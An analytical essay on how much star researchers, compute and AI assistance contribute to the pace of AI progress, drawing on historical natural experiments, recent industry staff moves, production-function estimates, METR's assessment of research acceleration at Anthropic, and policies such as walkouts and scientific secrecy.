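The collapse of the Soviet Union allowed economists to study the reverse case, in which researchers arrive in a field. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. From 1992 to 2008, the average émigré to the United States published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician. Decades of separation had also left the two countries with different specialities. Soviet mathematicians had written 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used these differences to compare Americans in fields that received many newcomers and new ideas with Americans in fields that received few.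 Their sample included 29,392 American mathematicians.

The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They wrote fewer highly cited papers, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' output roughly made up for the loss, and the economists found no evidence that the total had grown much. The likely reason is that mathematicians were competing for a limited number of jobs, journal pages and readers. In 1991, 12 percent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, while people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs.

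If adding stars mostly displaces other people, removing stars should let some of those people back in. This would help explain why the biologists' subfields recovered. In AI, chips may be the scarce resource, as faculty jobs were in mathematics, so when a leading researcher leaves, somebody else gets to run experiments. The loss to the field then depends on how much worse the replacement's experiments are, which can't be inferred from the mathematicians' papers. Paper counts are also a crude measure of progress, since a hundred competent papers may not make up for one major theorem.

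The First World War had a much worse effect on science, although most of the scientists survived. Scientists on each side lost access to the other side's journals and conferences, and an Allied boycott prolonged the isolation after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) covers papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. The share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent. Before the war, American biochemistry had relied heavily on the other side's best work, while American biology had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the output of American biochemists fell by about 30 percent relative to that of American biologists.

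Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers from the other side lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Iaria and colleagues found that scientists in the worst-affected fields had not died in unusual numbers. A field can therefore suffer badly even when its leading researchers are alive and working, if their results don't reach anyone else. AI companies that stop publishing may cause a milder version of this, though people who change jobs carry some results with them.

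The war also differed in scale from the death of one biologist. German scientists had won more than 40 percent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and American, British and French scientists lost contact with nearly all of them at once. When one star dies, hundreds of good scientists who know the latest results can step in, but nobody could step in for the whole of German chemistry. The quick recovery of the biologists' subfields is therefore good evidence about losing one researcher but weak evidence about losing several hundred at once.

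The losses to co-authors, students and the German departments were large and lasted for years or decades, and they are the most relevant evidence for a laboratory director estimating the effects of a departure. Governments concerned about a whole field slowing can learn more from the subfields of star researchers who died, American mathematics and wartime science. These cases suggest that a field mostly replaces or redirects the work of a single star, but loses a great deal when much of its best research disappears at once.

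### Staff moves between AI companies

OpenAI lost much of its research leadership in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of its work on reinforcement learning, went to Anthropic in August. In September, chief technology officer Mira Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and research vice-president Barret Zoph announced their departures on the same day. Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, left in December.

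OpenAI didn't visibly stall. It announced its reasoning model o3 less than three months after Murati's departure and released GPT-5 the following August. Its pretraining loss hardly improved over the same period, but the departures don't explain this very well, because the flat stretch began with GPT-4, more than a year before Sutskever left. The steep improvement in 2026 then came mostly without the people who had left. Their departures may still have slowed OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can tell how fast it would have moved if they had stayed.

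After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, Meta offered enormous pay to researchers at other companies. Fortune reported in June that Meta had hired four researchers from OpenAI: Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao, Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu, who had led the perception team. Zhao became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group a month later.

The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta reported that its new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, its model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Some of this very large gain was probably catch-up, from methods that the new staff had already seen work elsewhere. Llama 4 had been well behind the best models, and Muse Spark brought Meta closer to its rivals without putting it clearly ahead of them. Meta had also rebuilt its training software and bought huge numbers of chips, so the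 recruits were not responsible for all of the improvement. According to Axios, several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that researchers can change employers, and what they work on, without leaving the field. Murati founded it in February 2025, with Schulman as chief scientist and Zoph as chief technology officer. Investors put in about $2 billion before it had a product. Its first product, released that October, was a service for customizing other developers' open-weight models, so people who had helped build ChatGPT spent their first months there on something other than a frontier model. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026. That summer, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She too reportedly returned to OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

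These moves can't show what would happen if the same people stopped working on AI, because almost all of them kept doing similar research somewhere else. The moves also weren't random. Meta recruited because it was behind, and a company that is behind has more room to improve, regardless of whom it hires.

There is also no good comparison group. Azoulay and his colleagues had about ten unaffected subfields for every one that lost a star. Only a handful of companies train leading AI models, and each hires from the others, so almost every departure from one company affects another. In the same summer, Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Using OpenAI or Anthropic as the unaffected comparison for Google would count the same people twice, as a loss for Google and a gain for the company they joined.

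Sutskever is perhaps the closest example of a leading researcher leaving the field. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had published almost nothing and released no model by the end of 2025, so other researchers got little from his work after May 2024. AI progress did not slow during that time, and by several measures it sped up. But one person is a very small sample, and any effect could take years to appear. OpenAI, where he had worked for more than eight years, was still using his earlier ideas, and co-authors who lost a leading biologist took three or four years to show a clear decline.

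### How many departures would halve the pace?

On LessWrong in 2026, Coelho asked how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year. Coelho assumed that someone knows who the best researchers are and picks those whose departure would slow progress the most, and that companies can hire replacements immediately.

One respondent estimated how many people the field would have to lose for progress to halve, with a 75 percent interval from 25 to 1,000. They guessed that OpenAI had 4,500 staff, Anthropic 2,500 and Google DeepMind 6,000, then roughly doubled each number to allow for hiring, for a total of 25,000. The top 1 percent would then be 250 people, and the respondent judged that losing the best 100 would probably halve progress. They said they had no inside knowledge.

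The estimate that progress would halve if 100 people left assumes that the best 100 people, or 0.4 percent of the total, produce about half of all progress. The low end of the interval assumes that 25 people do. The staff numbers contribute little to the estimate, because the halving does not follow from there being 250 people in the top 1 percent.

Coelho suggested a more explicit starting point of 10,000 researchers, of whom the best 20 percent do 80 percent of the work. These assumptions still don't determine the answer, because they don't specify how the work is divided within the best 20 percent. Two distributions that both satisfy the 80/20 rule give very different results.

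In a power law, the researcher ranked r produces 1/r^s as much as the best one. With 10,000 people, an exponent s of 0.95 satisfies the rule. The best researcher then does 8 percent of all the work, the best ten do 25 percent, and the best 135 do half. (The textbook Pareto formula, which treats the population as unlimited, puts even more of the work at the very top and gives 67.)

In a log-normal distribution, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, the share of work done by the best fraction p of researchers is

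share = Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the best fraction p begins. For the best 20 percent, z is 0.84, so a share of 80 percent requires a σ of 1.68. The share is one half when z equals σ, which happens for the best 4.6 percent, or about 460 people.

The answer therefore differs by a factor of 3.4 between the two distributions, even though both obey the same rule. Using 25,000 people instead of 10,000 raises the results to about 305 and 1,155, which are 2.3 to 2.5 times the earlier figures. Under the 80/20 rule, the reply's best 100 out of 25,000 people would do 40 percent of the work in the power law and 17 percent in the log-normal. Its best 25 would do 28 percent in the power law and 8 percent in the log-normal.

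Even the log-normal version assumes that a researcher who only just makes the top 1 percent is 50 times as productive as the median one. If that researcher were only 10 times as productive as the median, the best 1,600 of the 10,000 researchers would do half of the work.

All these figures assume that nobody makes up for any of the lost work. This contradicts both Coelho's condition that companies can hire replacements and the evidence from biology. The table shows how many of the 10,000 would have to leave if replacements, remaining staff and rival companies together made up for part of the lost work.

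| Lost work that others make up | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 460 |
| A quarter | 630 | 1,050 |
| Half | All 10,000 | All 10,000 |

The last row follows from simple arithmetic. If others make up half of whatever is lost, the departure of people who did half of the work slows the field by only a quarter. To halve the pace, the leavers would have to account for all of it. (In practice the rate of replacement would fall long before then, because few people would remain to step in.)

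This makes the replacement rate the most important number in the estimate, and the natural experiments don't provide it. The biologists' subfields took five years to make up for the collaborators' lost papers, and each had lost only one star. Losing several hundred AI researchers at once would be closer to the wartime case, where replacement largely failed. Departures on that scale could also break up teams or lead other people to leave, as happened in German departments that lost stars, and the table doesn't include these effects.

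The one-year deadline works in the other direction, because companies would keep releasing models they had already begun to train and could keep adopting methods the leavers had already found. A large walkout might halve the rate of new discoveries within months while publicly available models kept improving for much of the year. The reply made the opposite guess about OpenAI, that the departure of some 50 senior people could have slowed the company at least twofold. OpenAI's later releases don't obviously support that, though they can't rule it out.

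Identifying the most productive researchers would also be harder than the question implies. CSET's three lists of the top AI researchers in the United States differed widely in whom they included. Each wrong choice would leave a more productive researcher at work, so a real list would need more names than a perfect one to have the same effect.

The estimate also attributes all progress to researchers, although part of it comes from larger computers. If growing compute supplies a third of frontier progress and would continue to do so after a walkout, the researchers' contribution would have to fall by three quarters to halve the total. If nobody who left were replaced, that would take about 1,300 departures under the power law and about 1,570 under the log-normal.

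## Researchers, computing power and AI as inputs to research

Researchers need scarce chips to test their ideas, and AI models now do a growing share of the work. How much one researcher matters depends on how these inputs combine. Simple estimates of how many researchers would have to leave to halve AI progress omit this, treating researchers' work as if it turned directly into discoveries.

### Labour and compute in one formula

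Economists describe this with a production function, which gives the output that a set of inputs produces. With equal weights on research labour L and experiment compute K, a common form is

Y = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. All three quantities start at 1, so a Y of 2 means twice the present pace. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a company would change its ratio of chips to researchers if their relative price changed by 1 percent. If chips become twice as expensive relative to researchers, a company with an elasticity of 1 halves the number of chips per researcher. At 0.5, it cuts the number by only 29 percent, because its researchers can't do much without chips.

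At an elasticity of 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = √(L·K). At 0.5, it becomes Y = 2/(1/L + 1/K). The table shows the pace of progress when labour changes and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | Pace at elasticity 1 | Pace at elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Twice as much | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Half as much | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| One tenth as much | 0.32 | 0.18 |

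At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the pace, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. Losing researchers would still slow down a company that is short of compute. Losing half of them reduces the pace slightly more at 0.5 than at 1, and losing nine tenths reduces it much more.

The elasticity also affects how many departures would halve the pace of progress. At an elasticity of 1, labour would have to fall to a quarter of its present level, which would take about 1,300 to 1,570 departures in Coelho's field of 10,000 researchers. At 0.5, labour would have to fall only to a third, which would take about 630 to 1,050. Both estimates assume that nobody makes up for the lost work.

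### How much weight to give labour

Equal weights are only a convenience. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025, *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*) give labour a weight of 0.80 and compute 0.20. They infer these weights from spending, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under that assumption, each input's share of an industry's income should in theory equal its weight, and employee pay is about 80 percent of the value added by American research organisations. With these weights, halving labour cuts the pace to 0.57 times its original level, and ten times the labour raises it to 6.3 times.

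The weights fit the long history fairly well. Computing power doubled about every two years, so it grew 32-fold in a decade. With a weight of 0.2, that growth implies a doubling of research output (32^0.2 = 2), and AI papers and patents doubled about once a decade. But performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. One reason may be that AI took a growing share of all computing. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022.

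A labour weight of 0.80 is probably too high for a leading AI company, which spends far more on chips than on salaries. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, according to a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026). Both sets of weights assume an elasticity of 1, so they can't be used to measure how tight the compute bottleneck is.

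If the elasticity is below 1, the bottleneck also shifts towards the input that grows more slowly. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. If research labour grew 1.75-fold in the same year and the elasticity were 0.5, losing 1 percent of labour would reduce progress by 0.5 percent at the start of the year and 0.63 percent at the end, because researchers would have become scarcer relative to chips. AI models that do research work counteract this scarcity.

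Greenblatt has also proposed a thought experiment about the bottleneck, in which a company has as much total compute as a leading AI company but fewer, weaker and much slower researchers. Most people would expect this company to make far less progress. If so, Greenblatt argues, they should also expect far more progress from a company whose researchers are much faster and better than today's.

At an elasticity of 1, this reasoning is exact. Cutting labour tenfold slows progress by a factor of 3.2, and increasing it tenfold speeds progress up by the same factor. At 0.5, the cut slows progress by a factor of 5.5, while the increase speeds it up by a factor of 1.8. Someone can therefore expect the slow company to fail and expect little from the fast one only if they believe that returns to labour fall off sharply just above the level companies have now. That sounds like a coincidence, though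 less of one if companies spend their money sensibly, because they would keep hiring until extra researchers no longer brought much more than extra chips.

### How much compute an idea needs

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine an extreme case in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much labour, while its compute would grow at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

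With equal weights, the formula gives 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 30 at an elasticity of 1, so the guesses cover most of the disagreement about the bottleneck. Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They expected the biggest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But results from small experiments may not hold for larger models. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3.

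The five interviewees disagreed most about how much researchers could improve at choosing experiments. One thought that many people already do this very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could bring large gains. The interviewers knew all five professionally and spoke to them in March 2024, before the first reasoning models were released.

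Records of past inventions suggest that compute limits algorithmic research less tightly. Barnett estimated how much compute went into the original experiments for the 36 pretraining innovations in his catalogue. The models in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations altogether, on machines with eight chips each. A training run of 10²⁵ operations uses 250,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they only reorganised a calculation. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have developed about half of the 36.

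Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5× a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations by 2028. But the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, so testing a new idea now takes less compute relative to training a leading model than it used to.

Barnett counts only reported experiments, which leaves out failures. Even if the Transformer's inventors ran 30 failed experiments of the same size for each one they published, they would have used only about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. A more serious omission is the computing power needed to check that a method still works in much larger models, which few of the original papers did. So a researcher with a few chips can often have a good idea and show that it works at small scale, but a company then has to decide which of many such ideas deserve an expensive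 test at large scale.

### Apples within reach

The production function treats an hour of AI work as interchangeable with some amount of human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. In their model, the possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an AI agent can reach only those below a certain height. Each unit of effort picks a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach. The share left on the tree is

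λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share of apples that the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Both kinds of spending reduce the number of low apples, on the left of the plus sign. Only spending on people reduces the number of high ones, on the right.

Suppose the tree has 100 apples, and the agent can reach the 40 lowest. For each $1 million spent on it, the agent picks half of the low apples that remain. For the same money, people pick 10 percent of all the apples that remain.

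| Total spent | Apples picked by the agent alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 10 |
| $2 million | 30 | 19 |
| $3 million | 35 | 27 |
| $4 million | 37.5 | 34 |
| $5 million | 39 | 41 |
| No limit | 40 | 100 |

The agent starts faster, but people overtake it with the fifth million. Running a second copy of the agent adds 10 apples instead of 20, and a third adds 5, because all the copies search the same branches. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but running the agent twice would not double the improvement.

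Suppose the agent has picked its 40 apples and a better model arrives that can reach 60. The new agent picks 10 of the extra 20 with the first million and 5 with the second, and soon runs out again. Each new model therefore gives a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the pace that people can sustain. In the production function, by contrast, more AI labour speeds up progress permanently.

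Cunningham and Shetty give every person the same reach, but one can extend their model to include a star researcher. Suppose 50 researchers can reach the same 90 of 100 apples, and the star can reach all of them. If one of the 50 leaves, the others soon pick the apples that person would have picked, but if the star leaves, the last ten stay on the tree until someone else can reach them. Star researchers would then matter because of the apples only they can reach, even if they pick few in total.

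Evidence from early 2026 fits the model well. Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve a small training program for about two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which made training 11 percent faster. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but they were mostly small adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent of the training time, compared with 21 percent for the Muon optimiser, a human invention. Newer AI models can certainly find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, but that doesn't show whether they will still run out of improvements to find.

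Jumps may also be hard to see. If companies release better models every few months, the jumps will look like a steady trend. The basic model also leaves out two effects: people's discoveries can open new areas for agents to search, and agents help people search faster. If one agent's discoveries improve the next agent enough, each jump will be larger than the last, and progress could continue without people.

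### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks that METR's staff spent working there, about 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

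The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

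METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that guess, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

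Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be very important evidence on whether chips limit research, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

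Anthropic's private estimates make the headline figure more credible. In a report in August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the report, the company's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

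The result also surprised well-informed forecasters, who had no obvious reason to want it to be true. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must provide all the extra speed, so they must arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If these two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of 1 between them, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers need to get through 4 to 9 times as much work.

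Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so holding the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses an increase of about tenfold for late 2026, and compares this to letting each researcher live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would probably not have had the same effect, because large teams are hard to coordinate.

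The amount of extra labour needed depends heavily on the formula. At an elasticity of 1, making methods arrive 2.5 times as fast takes 6.3 times the labour with equal weights, 5.3 times with Greenblatt's weights, and 3.1 times with Douglas and Verstyuk's. At an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour would be enough, because the pace can't more than double. If METR and Cotra are right, either the limit is less strict than that or AI has also helped researchers learn more from each experiment.

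Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. Their report is weak support for the estimate, because people judge their own speed badly. Kwa recalls a METR experiment in which programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had actually made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing.

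Kwa estimates the rise in output per researcher from the amount of code merged, rather than from self-reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output per researcher would rise by 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work ranges from 0.5 to 2. Kwa lowers it to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people would, or code that isn't much needed. With Greenblatt's weights, a 2.8-fold increase in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

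Kwa's figure covers only coding and an earlier period, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's. But output per researcher would have had to rise very quickly, from about 2.5 times in the spring to 10 times in the autumn. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The apple-picking model gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation, because it treats a jump from better agents as a lasting change in speed.

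### A late copy of OpenAI's speed-up

Anthropic may simply have gone through the same change as OpenAI about a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, soon after METR's assessment came out. In 2024, reasoning models roughly doubled the rate at which the best models' scores improved, and most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

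Each company has therefore sped up once, so progress across the industry is not four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up needs a different explanation, when large-scale reinforcement learning could account for both.

Reinforcement learning explains the start of Anthropic's acceleration quite well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a part then. OpenAI's record also supports this explanation. Its researchers also had strong coding agents in 2026, yet METR found no second break in the trend of OpenAI's models' measured abilities, although their pretraining loss began to fall faster. It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning explains why Anthropic's pace has stayed high, because METR's reasons for crediting AI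 are redacted.

The public scores fit several explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when the first Mythos model arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matches the data quite well. The apple-picking model would predict a jump like that, but a larger AI model would also produce one. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes named hiring as the biggest cause or one of the two biggest.

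Future scores should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic was only late to reinforcement learning, its scores should keep rising at their new, constant rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is causing the speedup, Anthropic's scores should rise faster as its researchers get better models, and OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run will make its trend harder to interpret.

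### Human judges of ideas

If AI takes over coding and experiments, the people who choose what to try could become more important. So far, AI has helped most with carrying out the work. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

The production function shows why this could make good judges more valuable. Suppose that a judge's choices make each experiment twice as informative, which is like doubling K. At an elasticity of 0.5, this speeds up progress by 33 percent when labour is 1. If AI raises labour to 10, the same judge speeds it up by 83 percent, because experiments are then almost the only limit on progress. At an elasticity of 1, the gain is 41 percent in both cases. One person can also direct far more work than before, which should strengthen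 the superstar effect on pay.

This assumes that AI remains worse at judging ideas than at carrying them out. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a big jump for a later internal model. Wang and colleagues' models also ranked untested changes much more accurately when they could read records of past experiments. If research taste is largely a memory of what has worked, a company can give it to a model by letting the model read its experiment logs, and competitors can't hire the model away as they could a researcher.

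AI can also make good judgement less necessary. A company that can test 100 ideas cheaply doesn't need someone to pick the best ten. This works for ideas whose value can be measured in small models. For methods that help only at large scale, a person or an AI still has to choose which ones to try.

How much a company loses when a judge leaves depends on how much research the judge directs and how much better the judge chooses than the best substitute. AI increases the amount of research and narrows the gap between the two. In Epoch AI's example, replacing the star with a very good researcher cuts the useful results from three per round to two. If an AI judge could get 2.5 on average, the loss would be a sixth instead of a third. If AI also tripled the number of experiments, the company would lose 1.5 results per round instead of 1, but this would be a smaller share of its results.

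Forecasts of how long people will keep their advantage over AI in research differ by years. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, AI would not close 90 percent of the gap in predicting experimental scores until October 2030. Predicting the next score in a series is also easier than choosing a research programme, so people could keep their advantage at the harder task for longer. But a company in a race might let AI choose experiments before it is as good at judging them as the company's best people, if it is much faster.

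## Policies that rely on a small number of researchers

Governments and campaigners who want to change the pace of AI can act on chips or on people. People may look like the easier target if only a few hundred of them can improve a leading model. Some proposals would slow the whole field by persuading researchers to stop or by forbidding some of their work. Others would put one country or company ahead by attracting researchers or keeping their knowledge from rivals. Almost all of these policies share four premises:

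- Someone can identify the important researchers or topics in advance.
- There are only a few of them.
- Others will not soon replace them.
- The delay or lead will last long enough to be useful.

A policy aimed at key researchers has less effect if it misses some of them or if others make up some of the lost work, and these reductions multiply. Suppose the key researchers produce 30 percent of a field's progress, the policy reaches half of them, and others make up half of the lost work. Progress then slows by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, and after a year the field is about four weeks behind. A four-week delay might determine which company releases a model first, but it would give a legislature little time to pass a law.

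### Quitting, pledges and walkouts

Some campaigners want to help researchers who are worried about safety leave the field. They argue that skilled researchers are not interchangeable, so a company loses time even if it fills the post. That is probably true, but the people who quit over safety may not be the ones who contribute most to progress. Their leaving also lowers the share of worried researchers at the company. Some of them start competitors. Brookings points out that Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI, and that some founders of such companies say they left to build AI with different values. Anthropic's founding added another leading company to the field, whatever its effect on safety.

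In July 2026, senior staff at major AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to slow AI development until safety and security measures catch up (ABC7 San Francisco, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). The letter had over 1,200 signatories (Boero, *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA*, 2026). If 1,200 average members of a field of 10,000 quit and nobody replaced them, research labour would fall by 12 percent. With equal weights on labour and compute, progress would slow by about 6 percent, or three weeks a year. A much smaller group could halve the pace only if it consisted of the very best researchers.

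Signing a letter also requires far less sacrifice than resigning. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention to AI safety by quitting. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that staff want more say over safety and have joined public campaigns. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop, so a walkout would need a demand that both groups could support.

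Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invited the general public, not AI researchers in particular, to walk out on October 20. Its partners included a nurses' union and a climate group. Such a walkout could put pressure on politicians, but it wouldn't take any labour away from AI companies.

A threat by a company's staff to resign together can be much stronger than the same number of resignations spread over a year. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Nobody had to identify the key researchers, because nearly everyone had signed. The board also couldn't replace 700 people in a week, even if it could have done so in a year. However, Microsoft had offered the staff jobs. Many also stood to gain financially from keeping the company intact, whereas a walkout to slow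 AI would reduce the value of their shares.

Refusing one kind of work is easier to organise, but others may do the work instead. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

Such refusals have little legal protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not give researchers a right to keep their jobs if they refuse to improve a model.

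### Szilard's attempt to keep a secret

Scientists have tried to hold back dangerous results before. In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Physicists had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released at least two neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to raise the idea of physicists keeping any such finding to themselves.

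The conditions were unusually favourable because only a few laboratories could do the experiment, Szilard knew who led them, and leading British physicists were willing to cooperate. But Joliot's team found the extra neutrons and published the result in *Nature* on March 18. Two groups at Columbia University, one including Szilard, found them at about the same time and delayed their papers. When Szilard's allies cabled a formal proposal to Paris, the French team replied that it was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported related work. The Columbia groups then published too.

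On April 22, Joliot's team published an estimate that each split released 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). By the end of the month, two groups of German scientists had alerted their government to the possibility of nuclear energy or explosives. Joliot's refusal alone had been enough to defeat the plan, but even if he had agreed, the secret might not have lasted long, since three teams had found the neutrons within weeks of one another.

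Szilard had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs few enough to be a promising material for a reactor. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd, but Szilard pressed for it, and their colleague George Pegram decided not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured the same quantity and got a value that was too high, probably because his graphite was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which came mainly from a single plant in Norway.

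It is uncertain whether withholding the American figure stopped the German bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had recognised the problem of impurities, and the historian Mark Walker argues that the German army rejected purer graphite because of its cost. Publishing the figure would have exposed Bothe's error, but it might not have changed the army's decision.

Secrecy about whether uranium released extra neutrons would have gained little time, because several teams could quickly check. The graphite measurement was easier to get wrong, and a rival that got it wrong had no particular reason to repeat it. In AI, secrecy might therefore be more useful for a result like the rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, which nobody publicly corrected for 26 months, than for a famous new architecture.

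Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He inferred that the Allies were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

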